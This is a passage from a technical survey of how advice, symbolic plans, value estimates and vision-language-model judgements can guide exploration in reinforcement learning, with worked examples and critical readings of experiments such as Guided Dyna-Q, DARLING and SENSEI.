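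The advice to avoid nails and holes did better on its own, even though it doesn't mention keys or doors. The best results came from combining it with the advice about keys and doors, with or without advice to get all the cookies. On these maps, the advice about keys and doors helped only when the learner was also told to avoid nails and holes.

Part of the advised learner's gain over plain R-MAX must come from knowing where the objects are. The advised learner uses the coordinates of every key, door, nail and hole to compute its scores and warnings, while plain R-MAX has none of these and finds each hole by falling into it. The learner given bad advice in the nail room is a partial control, because it had the same coordinates and still started poorly. Coordinates therefore do not help by themselves, but the experiments don't show how much a good formula would help a learner with a worse map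 of the objects.

The distance estimates ignore walls, so a cookie just behind one looks close even if the learner has to go through two doors to reach it. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the advice sometimes directs the learner to a cookie in a different room. They suggest letting the adviser prioritize some parts of the advice, since a key matters more than a cookie, and combining advice with hard constraints.

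### Moves that sometimes fail

In a talk about the paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues presented a version for a grid in which each move fails with probability 0.2. This version builds on MBIE-EB, a model-based algorithm by Strehl and Littman (2008). MBIE-EB adds a bonus of β/√*n* to the value of a state-action pair that the learner has tried *n* times, rather than classifying each pair as known or unknown. After 100 tries, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one.

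The advice enters with a weight α between 0 and 1. An untried pair starts with the value

$$\hat Q(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\alpha\,\hat h(s,a)$$

and the learner then plans with

$$\hat Q(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\hat R(s,a)-\alpha+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Setting α = 0 gives plain MBIE-EB. With α = 1, the learner ignores the rewards and instead counts each move as −1. It values an untried pair at minus the estimated number of moves to the next thing the advice recommends. A warning adds a large constant to the score, which Toro Icarte and colleagues set to 1,000 on a poster about the work. The move onto the nail in the earlier example would then score 1,002, compared with 4 for the moves around it.

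The results resemble those from the deterministic grid. Over about 15,000 moves, full advice gave the best early policies, partial advice helped less, and the learner recovered after being advised to visit every nail. This is the main evidence that the approach still works when actions have random effects, but it comes from one small map and no theorem supports it.

The weight α should be chosen with some care, because the penalty of α per move doesn't shrink as the learner gains experience. In the earlier example, the 20-move route over three nails is worth 954 and the 30-move detour is worth 971. Without discounting, their blended values are 954(1 − α) − 20α and 971(1 − α) − 30α, so the detour has the higher value only while α is below about 0.63. Above that, even a learner with a perfect model would keep crossing the nails, unless it computes its final policy from the real rewards alone.

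### Replacing the hand-written distances

The background-knowledge function is easy to write for a grid but hard for most other environments. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Kantaros and Wang (2024) get the distances from the learned model instead. Their formula is the task itself, so the robot can't depart from it as it could from advice, but the exploration method would work for advice too.

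The robot usually takes the action that looks best so far. With a small probability it explores instead, taking either a random action or one chosen using the automaton. To choose that action, the robot identifies the places that would bring the automaton one arrow closer to accepting and finds the shortest routes to them in its model. Among routes of equal length, it picks the one most likely to succeed. For example, a robot might be in the middle of a corridor, three cells from an exit on either side. If it estimates that the moves to the right succeed with probabilities 0.51, 0.9 and 1, and the moves to the left with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the whole routes succeed with probabilities 0.459 and 0.324, so it tries the right.

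Shorter routes rank ahead of more reliable ones, which can lead to poor suggestions. In another example, the robot prefers a two-move route that works 49 per cent of the time to a four-move route that always works. Poor suggestions do limited damage because the final policy comes from Q-learning, which uses no model. An error in the model misdirects some of the exploration, but further experience corrects the learned values.

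Kantaros and Wang prove that a suggestion is more likely than random exploration to make progress on the next move, provided that the suggested action reaches each of the closer states at least as often as a random action reaches any one of them. The robot can't check this condition because it depends on the true probabilities. In their experiments, the method needed less experience than random exploration and two standard alternatives, and its advantage grew with problem size. But when the distances are learned rather than hand-written, the suggestion is a random action until the robot has found a route to the key, because its model contains no such route before then.

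### Continuous worlds

In a continuous world the learner may never visit the same state twice, but the automaton still has only a handful of states. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, use this to guide simulated robots. Again the formula is the task. Their method first assumes that the robot will follow each arrow out of an automaton state with equal probability, and computes how valuable each automaton state would be if that were so. The robot then receives an extra reward of

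$$\gamma\,V(b')-V(b)$$

when the automaton moves from state *b* to state *b′*, where γ is 1 except on arrival in an accepting state. As the robot gains experience, the observed frequencies gradually replace the assumed ones. Without the optimistic assumption every value would be zero until the robot had finished the task once by accident.

The test tasks included lining up three cubes with a robot arm, making a two-legged "cheetah" do continuous front flips, and getting a four-legged robot through a narrow corridor. The method roughly matched the better alternatives on easy tasks and tended to beat them where exploration was harder, though the results were noisy. The robots learned a model of the automaton's transitions, but not of their own movements.

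The method doesn't need an estimate of the distance to the key, but the robot gets no extra reward while the automaton stays in the same state. A learner in the grid would get one reward for picking up the key and another for reaching the door, but none in between to guide it to the door.

### Wrong advice when outcomes are random

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to the original idea of advice that the learner may ignore. Its learner builds no model and tries to maximise its average reward over an endless task. The advice has the form "always *p*". A function Φ is high for every state and action from which the learner can be sure of following the advice, and lower elsewhere. On each move, the learner receives the change in Φ as an extra reward. These changes add up to zero over any loop that returns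 to the same state and action, so the learner can't gain reward by stepping on and off a favoured square, as it could with the naive reward of 5 for standing next to the key. Jiang and colleagues prove that the best policy for the original rewards can still be recovered, whatever the advice.

In one test, a cleaning robot was advised to stay in the kitchen. Dirt appeared and disappeared at random. When only the kitchen got dirty, the robot learned much faster than one without advice, but a robot that could never leave the kitchen did even better from the start. When part of the corridor also needed cleaning, the advised robot learned to clean it, while the robot confined to the kitchen never did. The result was similar with a cart that balances a pole. The advice was to stay within 2 units of the centre, but the cart earned rewards within 2.4 units, so treating the advice as a strict rule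 reduced its reward.

These results support using advice rather than constraints when the adviser is slightly wrong. Jiang and colleagues leave advisers who mean harm to future work. The method also requires information in advance about which outcomes are possible, because this determines where the advice is safe to follow. For the cart, Jiang and colleagues got this information from a simple prediction of its next position.

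In search programs, too, advice can either prune or guide. Monte Carlo tree search plans by simulating many possible futures, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (2020) uses advice to cut branches from the search. The program plans with a given model rather than learning one. A lemma in the paper shows that the cuts leave the best value unchanged if an optimal strategy obeys the advice. The advice is effectively a constraint, and an adviser with partial knowledge can't guarantee that an optimal strategy satisfies it.

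*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner discard bad advice. The adviser states which sequences of events could earn a reward. In one example, an office robot earns a reward of 100 for visiting *b*, *d* and *c* in that order, and the adviser knows only that the robot must visit *b* at some point. The learner infers an automaton that predicts its rewards, and considers only automata that agree with the advice. If it earns a reward that the advice had ruled out, it drops that piece of advice and infers a new automaton. The learner converges to the best policy if episodes are long enough, even though moves don't always go as intended. The method needs no background-knowledge function, but it models only the rewards, not the effects of the learner's actions.

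Dropping advice in this way works only when experience can contradict it. "Visit every nail" contains no prediction about rewards, so no observed reward can contradict it. An adviser may also wrongly list a worthless sequence as promising. Trying the sequence and earning nothing doesn't contradict that advice, because the adviser said only that the sequence could earn something.

Advice can also fail for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. In *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning*, Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli (2026) extracted rules from demonstrations of a rover that samples rocks and used them to bias a Q-learner, which builds no model. Learning with temporal rules worked better than unguided learning on grids of 5, 10 and 15 squares a side, and rules learned on small maps still worked on large ones. Rules that ignored time made the learner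 perform worse than it did without advice, although rules of that kind had helped planners on such problems in earlier work.

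## Starting from a planner's plans and rough value estimates

An adviser who writes "get the key, then go to the door" leaves the learner to find the route. A planner can find the route too. This program uses written rules about what each action requires and causes to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The learner can then start by trying those actions. If it also has a rough estimate of how much reward each unknown state-action pair could lead to, it can avoid ever trying some pairs.

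### Written rules and what they leave out

A planner describes a situation by the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold (or not hold) before the action is possible, and effects, the facts that it adds or removes. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, write the result of taking action *a* when the facts *S* are true as

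$$\delta(S,a)=\bigl(S\setminus \mathrm{eff}^-(a)\bigr)\cup \mathrm{eff}^+(a)$$

where eff⁻ contains the facts the action removes and eff⁺ the facts it adds.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, facing the closed door of a lab. Opening the door requires the robot to face it, and replaces the fact "door closed" with "door open". Going through requires an open door, and replaces "in the corridor" with "in the lab". To get the robot into the lab, a planner chains these two actions. The rules don't depend on the goal, so the same few rules cover every errand in the building. Every plan the planner produces is valid under the rules, whereas a language model can propose plans that break them.

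The planner's rules only describe what an action does when it works. The office robot in *Guiding Robot Exploration in Reinforcement Learning via Automated Planning* (Hayamizu, Amiri and colleagues, 2021) has no arm, so to open a door it displays a request for help and waits for someone to come by. Somebody is usually near some doors, but at others the robot may wait a long time. The planner treats opening either kind of door as a single step that always succeeds.

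Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016), in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, describe a robot in a simulated building that relied on such plans alone. It picked one of two equally short plans at random. One plan took it to its destination in about 93 seconds. The other led to a closed door that nobody was there to open. After each failed request, the robot planned again, found that opening the same door was still the shortest way, and stood there until the five-minute limit ran out.

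### Guided Dyna-Q

Hayamizu and colleagues give the plans to a learner that can find out which doors are worth the wait. Their method, Guided Dyna-Q, builds on Dyna-Q, which learns both from real moves and from practice in its own model. It works like this:

1. Before the robot moves, the learner sets every reward and action value to zero and assumes that every action leads back to the starting state.
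2. The planner computes the shortest plans from the start to the goal. For every state-action pair on any of them, the learner changes the assumed reward to the maximum, *R*max. It then computes a first policy from this model.
3. The robot takes the action with the highest value or, one time in ten, a random action. The learner updates that action's value and adds the outcome and reward to its counts.
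4. Once the robot has tried a pair more than *m* times, the learner replaces the assumed outcome and reward with the frequencies and average it has observed.
5. The planner computes the shortest plans again, this time from the robot's present position. The learner picks one of these plans at random, picks a step from it at random, and updates the value of that step from its model. It does this *N* times, then returns to step 3.

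R-MAX assumes the maximum reward for every unknown state-action pair, while Guided Dyna-Q assumes it only for pairs on a shortest plan, so the robot tries those first. Guided Dyna-Q also concentrates its simulated practice on steps that the planner identifies as useful, whereas plain Dyna-Q practices any steps the robot has already taken.

Real experience gradually overrides the planner's advice. Suppose each move or request costs 1, and the shortest plan goes through a door that opens on one request in five, so getting through costs 5 on average. Another door always opens at the first request but is three moves further away, so that route costs 4. At first the learner prefers the difficult door because of its assumed reward. After the learner has tried that door *m* times, its model uses the real success rate, and the easy door has the higher value.

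### Tests in an office

The simulated office had seven areas, each divided into four parts, and six doors, three of which were hard to get through. The robot received a reward of 20 for reaching its goal, −20 if it had not arrived after 20 actions, and −1 for every other action. Hayamizu and colleagues set four tasks, each with its own start and goal, and ran each method ten times on every task, with 2,500 episodes per run. They compared Guided Dyna-Q with Dyna-Q, Q-learning and DARLING, Leonetti and colleagues' method. Guided Dyna-Q learned fastest on all four tasks.

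They also counted how often the robot entered areas irrelevant to its task, meaning that no optimal plan passes through them. For Task D these were Areas 2 and 5. The table gives the average number of visits, with Area 7 as an example of a relevant area.

| Task D | Guided Dyna-Q | DARLING | Dyna-Q | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 (irrelevant) | 37.2 | 282.1 | 395.0 | 479.8 |
| Area 5 (irrelevant) | 6.7 | 12.3 | 169.2 | 127.4 |
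| Area 7 (relevant) | 570.0 | 394.3 | 344.0 | 0.5 |

Guided Dyna-Q does not always do better than DARLING. In Task A, the robot entered the irrelevant Area 2 an average of 14.3 times with Guided Dyna-Q and 10.0 times with DARLING. A low count can also mean that the robot rarely reached the goal. In Task C, the robot entered the irrelevant Area 7 only 0.6 times with Q-learning, less often than with any other method, but it also reached Area 6, where every route to the goal ends, only 0.5 times.

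In another test, Hayamizu and colleagues changed the goal after 2,500 episodes. Guided Dyna-Q adapted much faster than the other methods. What it had learned about the doors was still true, and the planner could immediately compute plans for the new goal.

Each trial on the real robot took up to 30 minutes, so Hayamizu and colleagues compared only two methods, on one task, over 30 trials. They penalized each action by the time it took instead of by a fixed amount. They also forbade the robot to enter one long corridor, which is a constraint, not advice. With Guided Dyna-Q, the robot found the best route by its 22nd trial and received more reward than with Dyna-Q in every trial except the 17th. Dyna-Q found no useful route in 30 trials. Each method was run only once, and the robot relied on people who happened to be there to open doors, so luck may explain part of the difference.

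### Whether the plans cost anything in the long run

Hayamizu and colleagues argue that Guided Dyna-Q keeps the optimality guarantee of ordinary reinforcement learning because the plans impose no hard constraints. This is roughly right for the weakest such guarantee, which is that Q-learning finds the best policy in the limit if it keeps trying every state-action pair and gradually lowers its learning rate. Guided Dyna-Q's random actions ensure that it keeps trying every reachable pair, although the experiments used a fixed learning rate. But Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that such convergence results guarantee nothing about performance after a finite amount of experience.

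R-MAX has a stronger guarantee, which limits the number of steps on which it acts badly. The proof requires that the learner never undervalue an unknown state-action pair. Guided Dyna-Q gives pairs outside the plans an initial reward of zero, which may or may not undervalue them, depending on how the algorithm computes values. In the starting model, every action leads back to the start, where the learner could collect the planned rewards again. With *R*max = 20 and γ = 0.95, an exact solution of that model values every planned pair at 20/(1 − 0.95) = 400 and every other pair at 0.95 × 400 = 380. Both values are far above any return possible in the office, so the robot would soon try the unplanned pairs as well. However, the published procedure updates only the action that the current policy takes in each state, which can leave the values of the other actions at zero. The robot's few visits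 to irrelevant areas suggest that most unplanned pairs did start with low values.

An unplanned state-action pair whose value starts at zero looks worse than a plan that already earns something, so the robot tries it only when it acts at random. In the grid, where the learner has four moves to choose from, it makes any particular unplanned move with probability 1/40. If a better route begins with five of these moves, the chance of making them in a row is about one in 100 million. The planner reduces this problem by replanning from wherever a random move has taken the robot. If the shortest path from there continues along the better route, one random move can be enough to put the robot on it.

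Task C is the best evidence for the claim, because its best route was not a shortest plan. The two shortest plans went from Area 1 to Area 6, one through Area 2 and the other through Area 3, and both used difficult doors. The best route went from Area 1 to 3, then to 2 and then to 6, and Guided Dyna-Q found it earlier than the other methods did. But this was a mild test, because the two shortest plans together already contained every step of the best route except the crossing from 3 to 2. None of the experiments tested a route that lay mostly outside the plans.

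### DARLING: only actions from reasonable plans

Leonetti and colleagues' method, DARLING, uses the plans to limit which actions the learner can try. The planner computes every plan up to 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and a filter discards those with unnecessary steps, such as painting a wall on the way to the door. In each state, the learner may choose only from actions that appear in one of the remaining plans, and it learns from experience which of these is best. The learner builds no model of its own. If it unexpectedly reaches a state where it has no permitted action, the planner runs again from there and adds new plans.

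The longer plans are included because the planner counts steps without accounting for the reward each one brings. A route with two extra steps may well earn a higher total reward in practice.

One experiment shows how restricting a learner's choices can help it discover a better route. On a grid of 20 squares by 20, the direct route to the goal took ten moves and went through a door, while the shortest way round the wall took twelve. The door was always closed at first, and its chance of being closed fell steadily to zero over 600 episodes. The direct route became the better one after episode 200. DARLING, which restricted the learner to 53 of the 400 squares and 106 of the 1,526 actions, switched to the direct route at around episode 400. A learner without the restriction had not switched after 800 episodes.

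The unrestricted learner had learned to turn back from the door. To discover that the door now opened, it had to go against its current policy eight times in a row. It acted at random one time in five and had three moves available on each of these squares, so the chance of making all eight moves was about one in 2.6 billion. With DARLING, the planner had removed the move back, so after a single random step towards the door the learner had to go all the way. The restriction also raised the average reward over the first five episodes, from about −2,250 without DARLING to about −100 with it.

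Leonetti and colleagues then ran DARLING on a real robot for about two weeks, three to five hours a day. In one task the robot had to find a certain member of the department, who was often out or had the door closed. A robot that only followed plans went to the office, waited outside and failed in most episodes. By its 60th episode, the robot with DARLING had learned to go to a colleague who was reliably in and ask him instead, even though the rules didn't include how often people are in their offices.

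The learner may never find the best policy, however, because that policy may need an action that none of the plans contains. Leonetti and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it happened in an earlier simulation. They argue that a good policy learned quickly is more useful when the best one is out of reach anyway. In their simulated building, the unrestricted learner did not finish the first of three phases in 48 hours, while DARLING found the best route in all three phases in each of ten runs. But on the real robot, planning always stopped after ten seconds, so the time limit could exclude a good route just as easily as a bad one.

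It isn't clear that the restriction speeds up learning more than advice does. Guided Dyna-Q learned faster than DARLING in all four simulated office tasks. But it also learned from experience simulated by a model, which DARLING doesn't do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

Illanes and colleagues use plans more loosely. Each action in the plan becomes a subtask, such as fetching the mail, and a model-free learner learns how to do it. Their plans can leave the order of some steps open, so a robot that has to deliver both coffee and mail can learn which to fetch first, whereas a hand-written list of subgoals would fix the order. Their method learned good policies for new tasks up to ten times faster than standard reinforcement learning.

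### Why a planner should be too optimistic

Over-optimism in a planner is a defect if the robot only follows plans, but it is useful if the robot also learns. A learner can correct a plan that turns out worse than it looked, but it will never test a plan that the planner has ruled out.

Leonetti and colleagues prove a version of this. A planner with full knowledge of the probabilities keeps an action if its value is close enough to the best. A simpler planner that assumes one fixed outcome per action will keep it too, if the assumed outcome is at least as good as the action's average and the threshold for "close enough" is adjusted to match. Assuming the most likely outcome does not guarantee this. If a door is closed six times in ten, the planner will assume that the robot cannot get through and discard every route that uses the door.

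Some planners in their experiments made this mistake. These planners remembered their most recent observations of the door and assumed that it was still in its most frequent state. The one that remembered only a single observation found the door closed in the first episode, went round the wall from then on, and never saw the door open.

### Value estimates as advice

The same optimism can take the form of numbers. Jiang and colleagues' cleaning robot received an extra reward whenever it moved to a situation that a function Φ rated more highly. This technique is called potential-based shaping. With discounting, the extra reward for a move from *s* to *s′* is γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Over a route of *n* moves, almost everything cancels:

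$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

All routes from the present state share the term Φ(*s*₀), so only the rating of the last state distinguishes them. If the learner plans as far as the first unknown state-action pair and counts no reward beyond it, Φ serves as a rough estimate of the reward that might follow.

Shaping began as a technique for learners without a model. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, redefined it for learners that have one. Strehl and colleagues describe a version of R-MAX that takes the estimates directly. An adviser supplies a number *U*(*s*, *a*) for every pair, and the learner plans with

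$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') & \text{if it has tried the pair } m \text{ times}\\[4pt] U(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the hats mark estimates from the learner's own data. Plain R-MAX is the special case in which *U* is the highest value possible anywhere. The estimates are admissible if *U*(*s*, *a*) is never below the true value of taking that action and behaving as well as possible afterwards.

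In the grid, the adviser can easily get admissible estimates by counting the rows and columns from each square to the key and from the key to the door, as if nothing were in the way. Walls and nails can only make the real route worse. A planner can supply such estimates in other worlds if it assumes that every action succeeds at its lowest possible cost and its rules include every possible action. If the rules leave out a door, the estimates for routes through that door are too low.

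### A known route worth 990

Suppose the key is three columns to the right of the start and two rows up, and the door is four columns further to the right. With nothing in the way, the learner would need nine moves and earn 1,000 − 8 = 992. It does not discount future rewards, and it has already found an eleven-move route worth 990.

An untried pair is worth a detour from the start only if some route through it could earn more than 990. Any route from the start to the key and then to the door takes an odd number of moves, so only a nine-move route could be better. The possible nine-move routes include 17 pairs between the start and the key and 4 between the key and the door. In the open ten-by-ten room, only these 21 of about 800 pairs can justify leaving the known route at the start. The learner may try a few others if it runs into a wall and has to plan again from there, but it never needs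 to map the rest of the room.

An admissible estimate, unlike the scores from temporal advice, is an upper bound. A pair whose bound is below 990 therefore cannot be part of a better plan, so the learner can safely skip it.

This argument fails if even one estimate is too low. Suppose a wall crosses the room and has a single gap, through which the nine-move route passes. The adviser believes that the gap is blocked and gives the move through it an estimate that makes the whole route look worth 950. The learner already knows a route worth 990, so it never tries the gap and never gets evidence against the estimate. It loses 2 in every episode compared with the nine-move route. The loss is larger if the known route is worse. If the learner knew only the earlier 20-move route over the nails, worth 954, and the adviser made the same mistake about the detour worth 971, the learner would lose 17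 per episode.

If an estimate is too high, the only harm is the extra tries the learner needs to discover the error. An adviser who is unsure should therefore guess high, but if the guesses are too high everywhere, the method reduces to plain R-MAX.

Bad temporal advice only delays the learner, but a value estimate that is too low acts as a constraint on what it explores. Guided Dyna-Q would eventually find the gap, since one random move is enough. Random actions protect well against an isolated error like this, but poorly against a long run of errors.

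### What the theory promises

Strehl and colleagues measure a learner by the number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than the best. For R-MAX with admissible estimates, they prove that this number is at most about

$$\frac{S\,V_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^3}\;\Bigl|\{(s,a):U(s,a)\ge V^*(s)-\varepsilon\}\Bigr|$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here *S* is the number of states, *V*max is an upper limit on the estimates, and *V*\*(*s*) is the best value obtainable from state *s*. The last factor counts the pairs whose estimates reach to within ε of that value. Without advice it would be the number of all pairs.

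The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. In every state, at least one action keeps an estimate close to or above *V*\*(*s*), because the learner does not undervalue the best action. The learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, so with high probability it never takes one whose estimate started more than ε below *V*\*(*s*).

In the open room, without walls or nails, the straight-line estimates are exact. A move away from the target wastes two moves, so for a small ε only moves towards it count. Most squares have two such moves and squares in line with the target have one, which makes about 360 pairs out of 800. The guarantee therefore improves by a little more than half. The reduction to 21 pairs in the example is much larger because that learner always begins on the same square and never reaches most states, while the theorem has to cover every state the learner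 could be in.

For R-MAX, it matters only whether an estimate is above or below the best value in its state. If every estimate is even slightly above it, the learner may still have to try every state-action pair. Strehl and colleagues compare R-MAX with Delayed Q-learning, which builds no model and lowers its estimates step by step as it gains experience. The bound for Delayed Q-learning depends on the total amount by which the estimates exceed the best values, so close estimates help even if they rule out no pairs.

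Other results cover different kinds of learner. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) studies the regret of UCRL2, an optimistic model-based learner. Regret is the total reward a learner loses during learning compared with the best policy. The bound on UCRL2's regret grows with the largest expected loss of reward on the way from one state to another. Shaping changes the rewards but not the best policy, so it can change that loss and therefore the bound. Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, add shaped rewards to learners that seek out novelty. They prove that certain choices of shaping reduce the experience a learner needs without making its eventual policy worse, and their experiments support this. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, apply shaping to learners that keep a probability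 for each possible model of the world.

These bounds poorly predict how long learning takes in practice. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that learners with polynomial guarantees often explore far too much and collect little reward for a long time. Many earlier studies of such learners reported no experiments, or tuned the parameters until the guarantee no longer applied. The theory is more useful for showing which errors in the advice are harmless.

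### Values from a search program

An adviser can also get value estimates from a program that simulates many possible futures before each move. *Reinforcement learning with value advice* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) studies a learner with limited access to an oracle that gives the value of any action, assuming the learner acts optimally afterwards. The paper's algorithm, RLAdvice, uses these values to train a policy without learning a model.

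Values contain more information than a recommended move because they also show how much the choice matters. If two actions are worth 100 and 99, the learner loses little by picking the worse one, but if they are worth 100 and 5, it should concentrate on choosing correctly in that state.

RLAdvice is based on an imitation method called DAgger. The learner acts, the adviser evaluates the states the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the evaluations so far. This way it gets advice about the situations its own mistakes lead to, which a perfect player would never enter. Daswani and colleagues tested the algorithm on three Atari games. They had no true oracle, so they used estimates from UCT, a tree-search program. UCT needs a simulator, and searching before every move is slow, whereas the trained policy can act without search.

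The trained network may still differ from the slower search program in situations that the training data cover badly. In *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, Chakraborty, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2023) look for these situations with statistical model checking, which estimates from many sampled runs how likely a system is to behave as required. They then collect more advice where the network and the search program disagree. They demonstrated this method on Frozen Lake and Pac-Man. Comparing the two does not reveal the search program's own errors, so a network that copies the program perfectly will also copy its errors.

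## Taking exploration hints from language and vision models

A planner needs written rules and a search program needs a simulator, so someone has to describe the environment before either can give advice. Language and vision models have learned a lot about objects such as keys, doors and drawers from text and pictures. They can often give advice in an environment that nobody has formally described, although the advice may be wrong.

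### Asking which picture is more interesting

Much of what a learner finds by seeking out disagreement between its models is useless. Plan2Explore, a learner of this kind, controlled a robot arm at a simulated desk and mostly just stretched the arm. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, combined this curiosity with advice from GPT-4, which can compare images as well as read text. The method works like this:

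1. Plan2Explore explores the environment and collects images.
2. GPT-4 receives a short description of the environment and two of the images, and answers which is more interesting. It may also answer that both are, or that it has no clue.
3. A small neural network learns from these answers to score single images, so that the preferred image of a pair gets the higher score.
4. The learner explores. The network scores every image the learner sees, and the learner's world model learns to predict the score.

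Only step 2 needs GPT-4. Sancaktar and colleagues used 100,000 pairs for each of two dungeon games and 200,000 pairs for the desk, each seen from two camera angles. At the prices they report, that comes to about $200 per game and $1,200 for the desk.

Step 4 lets the learner score situations it has only imagined. Its world model predicts the future as compressed internal states, but the scoring network needs a picture. The learner could draw each imagined state first, but this is slow, and the drawings can be blurred or contain things that aren't there. Predicting the score from the internal state avoids the need to draw. The learner can then practise in its model how to reach a place it expects to be interesting. Sancaktar and colleagues also prevent the scores from changing what the world model learns about the learner's surroundings, so the advice affects only which data the learner collects.

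### Go, then explore

The learner's reward combines the predicted interest score $\hat r^{\text{sem}}$ with the disagreement $r^{\text{dis}}$ among eight small models. The weights depend on whether the score has reached a threshold *Q*:

$$r=\begin{cases}\alpha_{\text{go}}\,\hat r^{\text{sem}}+\beta_{\text{go}}\,r^{\text{dis}} & \text{if } \hat r^{\text{sem}}<Q\\[4pt] \alpha_{\text{explore}}\,\hat r^{\text{sem}}+\beta_{\text{explore}}\,r^{\text{dis}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

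In one of the dungeons, the two weights are 1 and 0.1 below the threshold, and 0.3 and 1 above it. *Q* is the 90th percentile of the predicted scores, so it rises as the learner's data include more interesting states.

Suppose *Q* is 0.8 and the learner is in an empty corner with an interest score of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.5. Its reward is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Next to a key, with a score of 0.9 and the same disagreement, the reward is 0.27 + 0.5 = 0.77. Doubling the disagreement would raise the reward by only 0.05 in the corner but by 0.5 next to the key. The learner therefore heads for the key first and then tries actions whose results it can't predict, such as picking up the key. Once it can predict everything there, the disagreement falls to 0 and the reward drops to 0.27. That is about the same as in the empty corner, so the learner has little reason to stay.

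For the desk, Sancaktar and colleagues set the weight on disagreement to 0 below the threshold, so the learner gets no reward for novelty until it has found something that scores well. If an important object wrongly received a low score, this reward would not direct the learner to it, whereas the advised version of R-MAX would still reach it eventually.

### Dungeons and a desk

Sancaktar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in MiniHack, a toolkit for building dungeon games. In the first, the learner has to find a key in a large room, unlock a smaller room and reach the exit. In the second, it has to find a key in a maze of rooms and open a chest with it. The learner sees only two squares in each direction. Each method explored for 500,000 steps in each of ten runs, without receiving the reward for completing the task. With GPT-4's advice, the learner picked up keys, opened the locked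 door, carried the key to the chest and completed both tasks more often than Plan2Explore did.

GPT-4 sometimes refused to process pictures of the first dungeon. Sancaktar and colleagues suspect this was because the hero's horned helmet looked satanic, so they replaced the hero with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. They also removed the entrance stairs from the pictures because GPT-4 sometimes mistook them for the exit.

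The second environment, Robodesk, is the simulated desk, with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. Over 1 million steps, the advised learner touched or moved most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore. It also did better on average than a model-free learner that seeks novel images. That learner mostly hit the buttons in the middle of the desk. The averages for single objects are rough because each method had only three runs.

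The original GPT-4 prompt for the desk described holding, pushing and stacking objects as interesting and a retracted arm as uninteresting. When GPT-4 wrote its own description from one picture instead, the learner handled the objects about as often. But Sancaktar and colleagues also influenced the data by selecting the image pairs with hand-written rules, which used information from the simulator to make sure that interesting images were compared with dull ones. They expect that a larger random sample would make these rules unnecessary.

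After the exploration in MiniHack, the learner received the task reward and trained with the world model it had built. It learned both tasks faster than learners that started with Plan2Explore's world model or with none. It also beat PPO, a standard method that builds no model. PPO needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently in the first dungeon, and Sancaktar and colleagues put the advantage at roughly a factor of 100. That figure can hardly include the 500,000 steps of exploration or the earlier 500,000 steps that supplied the images. If PPO needed 20 million steps, counting them brings the advantage below a factor of 20. The comparison with Plan2Explore is more informative about the advice, because starting with Plan2Explore's world model did not consistently beat starting with none. Exploring before the task therefore helped reliably only with advice.

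### Hovering beside the chest

Sancaktar and colleagues also tested a learner that received only the interest score, with no reward for disagreement. In the first dungeon, it often picked up the key but then didn't search enough to find the door. In the second, it carried the key to the chest and hovered there without opening it.

The learner earns a high interest score on every step it spends at the chest with the key, but opening the chest ends the episode. If the score is 0.9 and 100 steps remain, waiting earns 90 without discounting, while opening the chest earns nothing more. The naive reward of 5 for stepping next to the key had the same fault, which potential-based shaping avoids. Disagreement also helps, because it makes opening the chest worth trying until the learner can predict the result.

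At the desk, the learner with only the interest score kept to the buttons, the drawer and one of the blocks. It neglected the cabinet, the ball and the other block, which were farther from the arm's starting position. Sancaktar and colleagues tried adding disagreement with fixed weights, but none of the six combinations consistently did as well as the switch between "go" and "explore". When interest had a large weight, the learner again kept to the same few objects. With the switch, all four settings they tried did at least as well as Plan2Explore.

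### Noisy judgements and the first dataset

To measure how much GPT-4's mistakes hurt the method, Sancaktar and colleagues replaced it in the desk simulation with hand-written rules that could read the simulator's state. The rules counted a situation as interesting if, for example, an object was moving or the drawer was open. The learner interacted with objects more often under these rules than under GPT-4's advice, but both versions beat Plan2Explore on average. Better vision models should therefore make the method work better. Because the test compares a noisy adviser with an accurate one, it doesn't show what happens when the adviser systematically prefers the wrong things, as in the advice to visit every nail.

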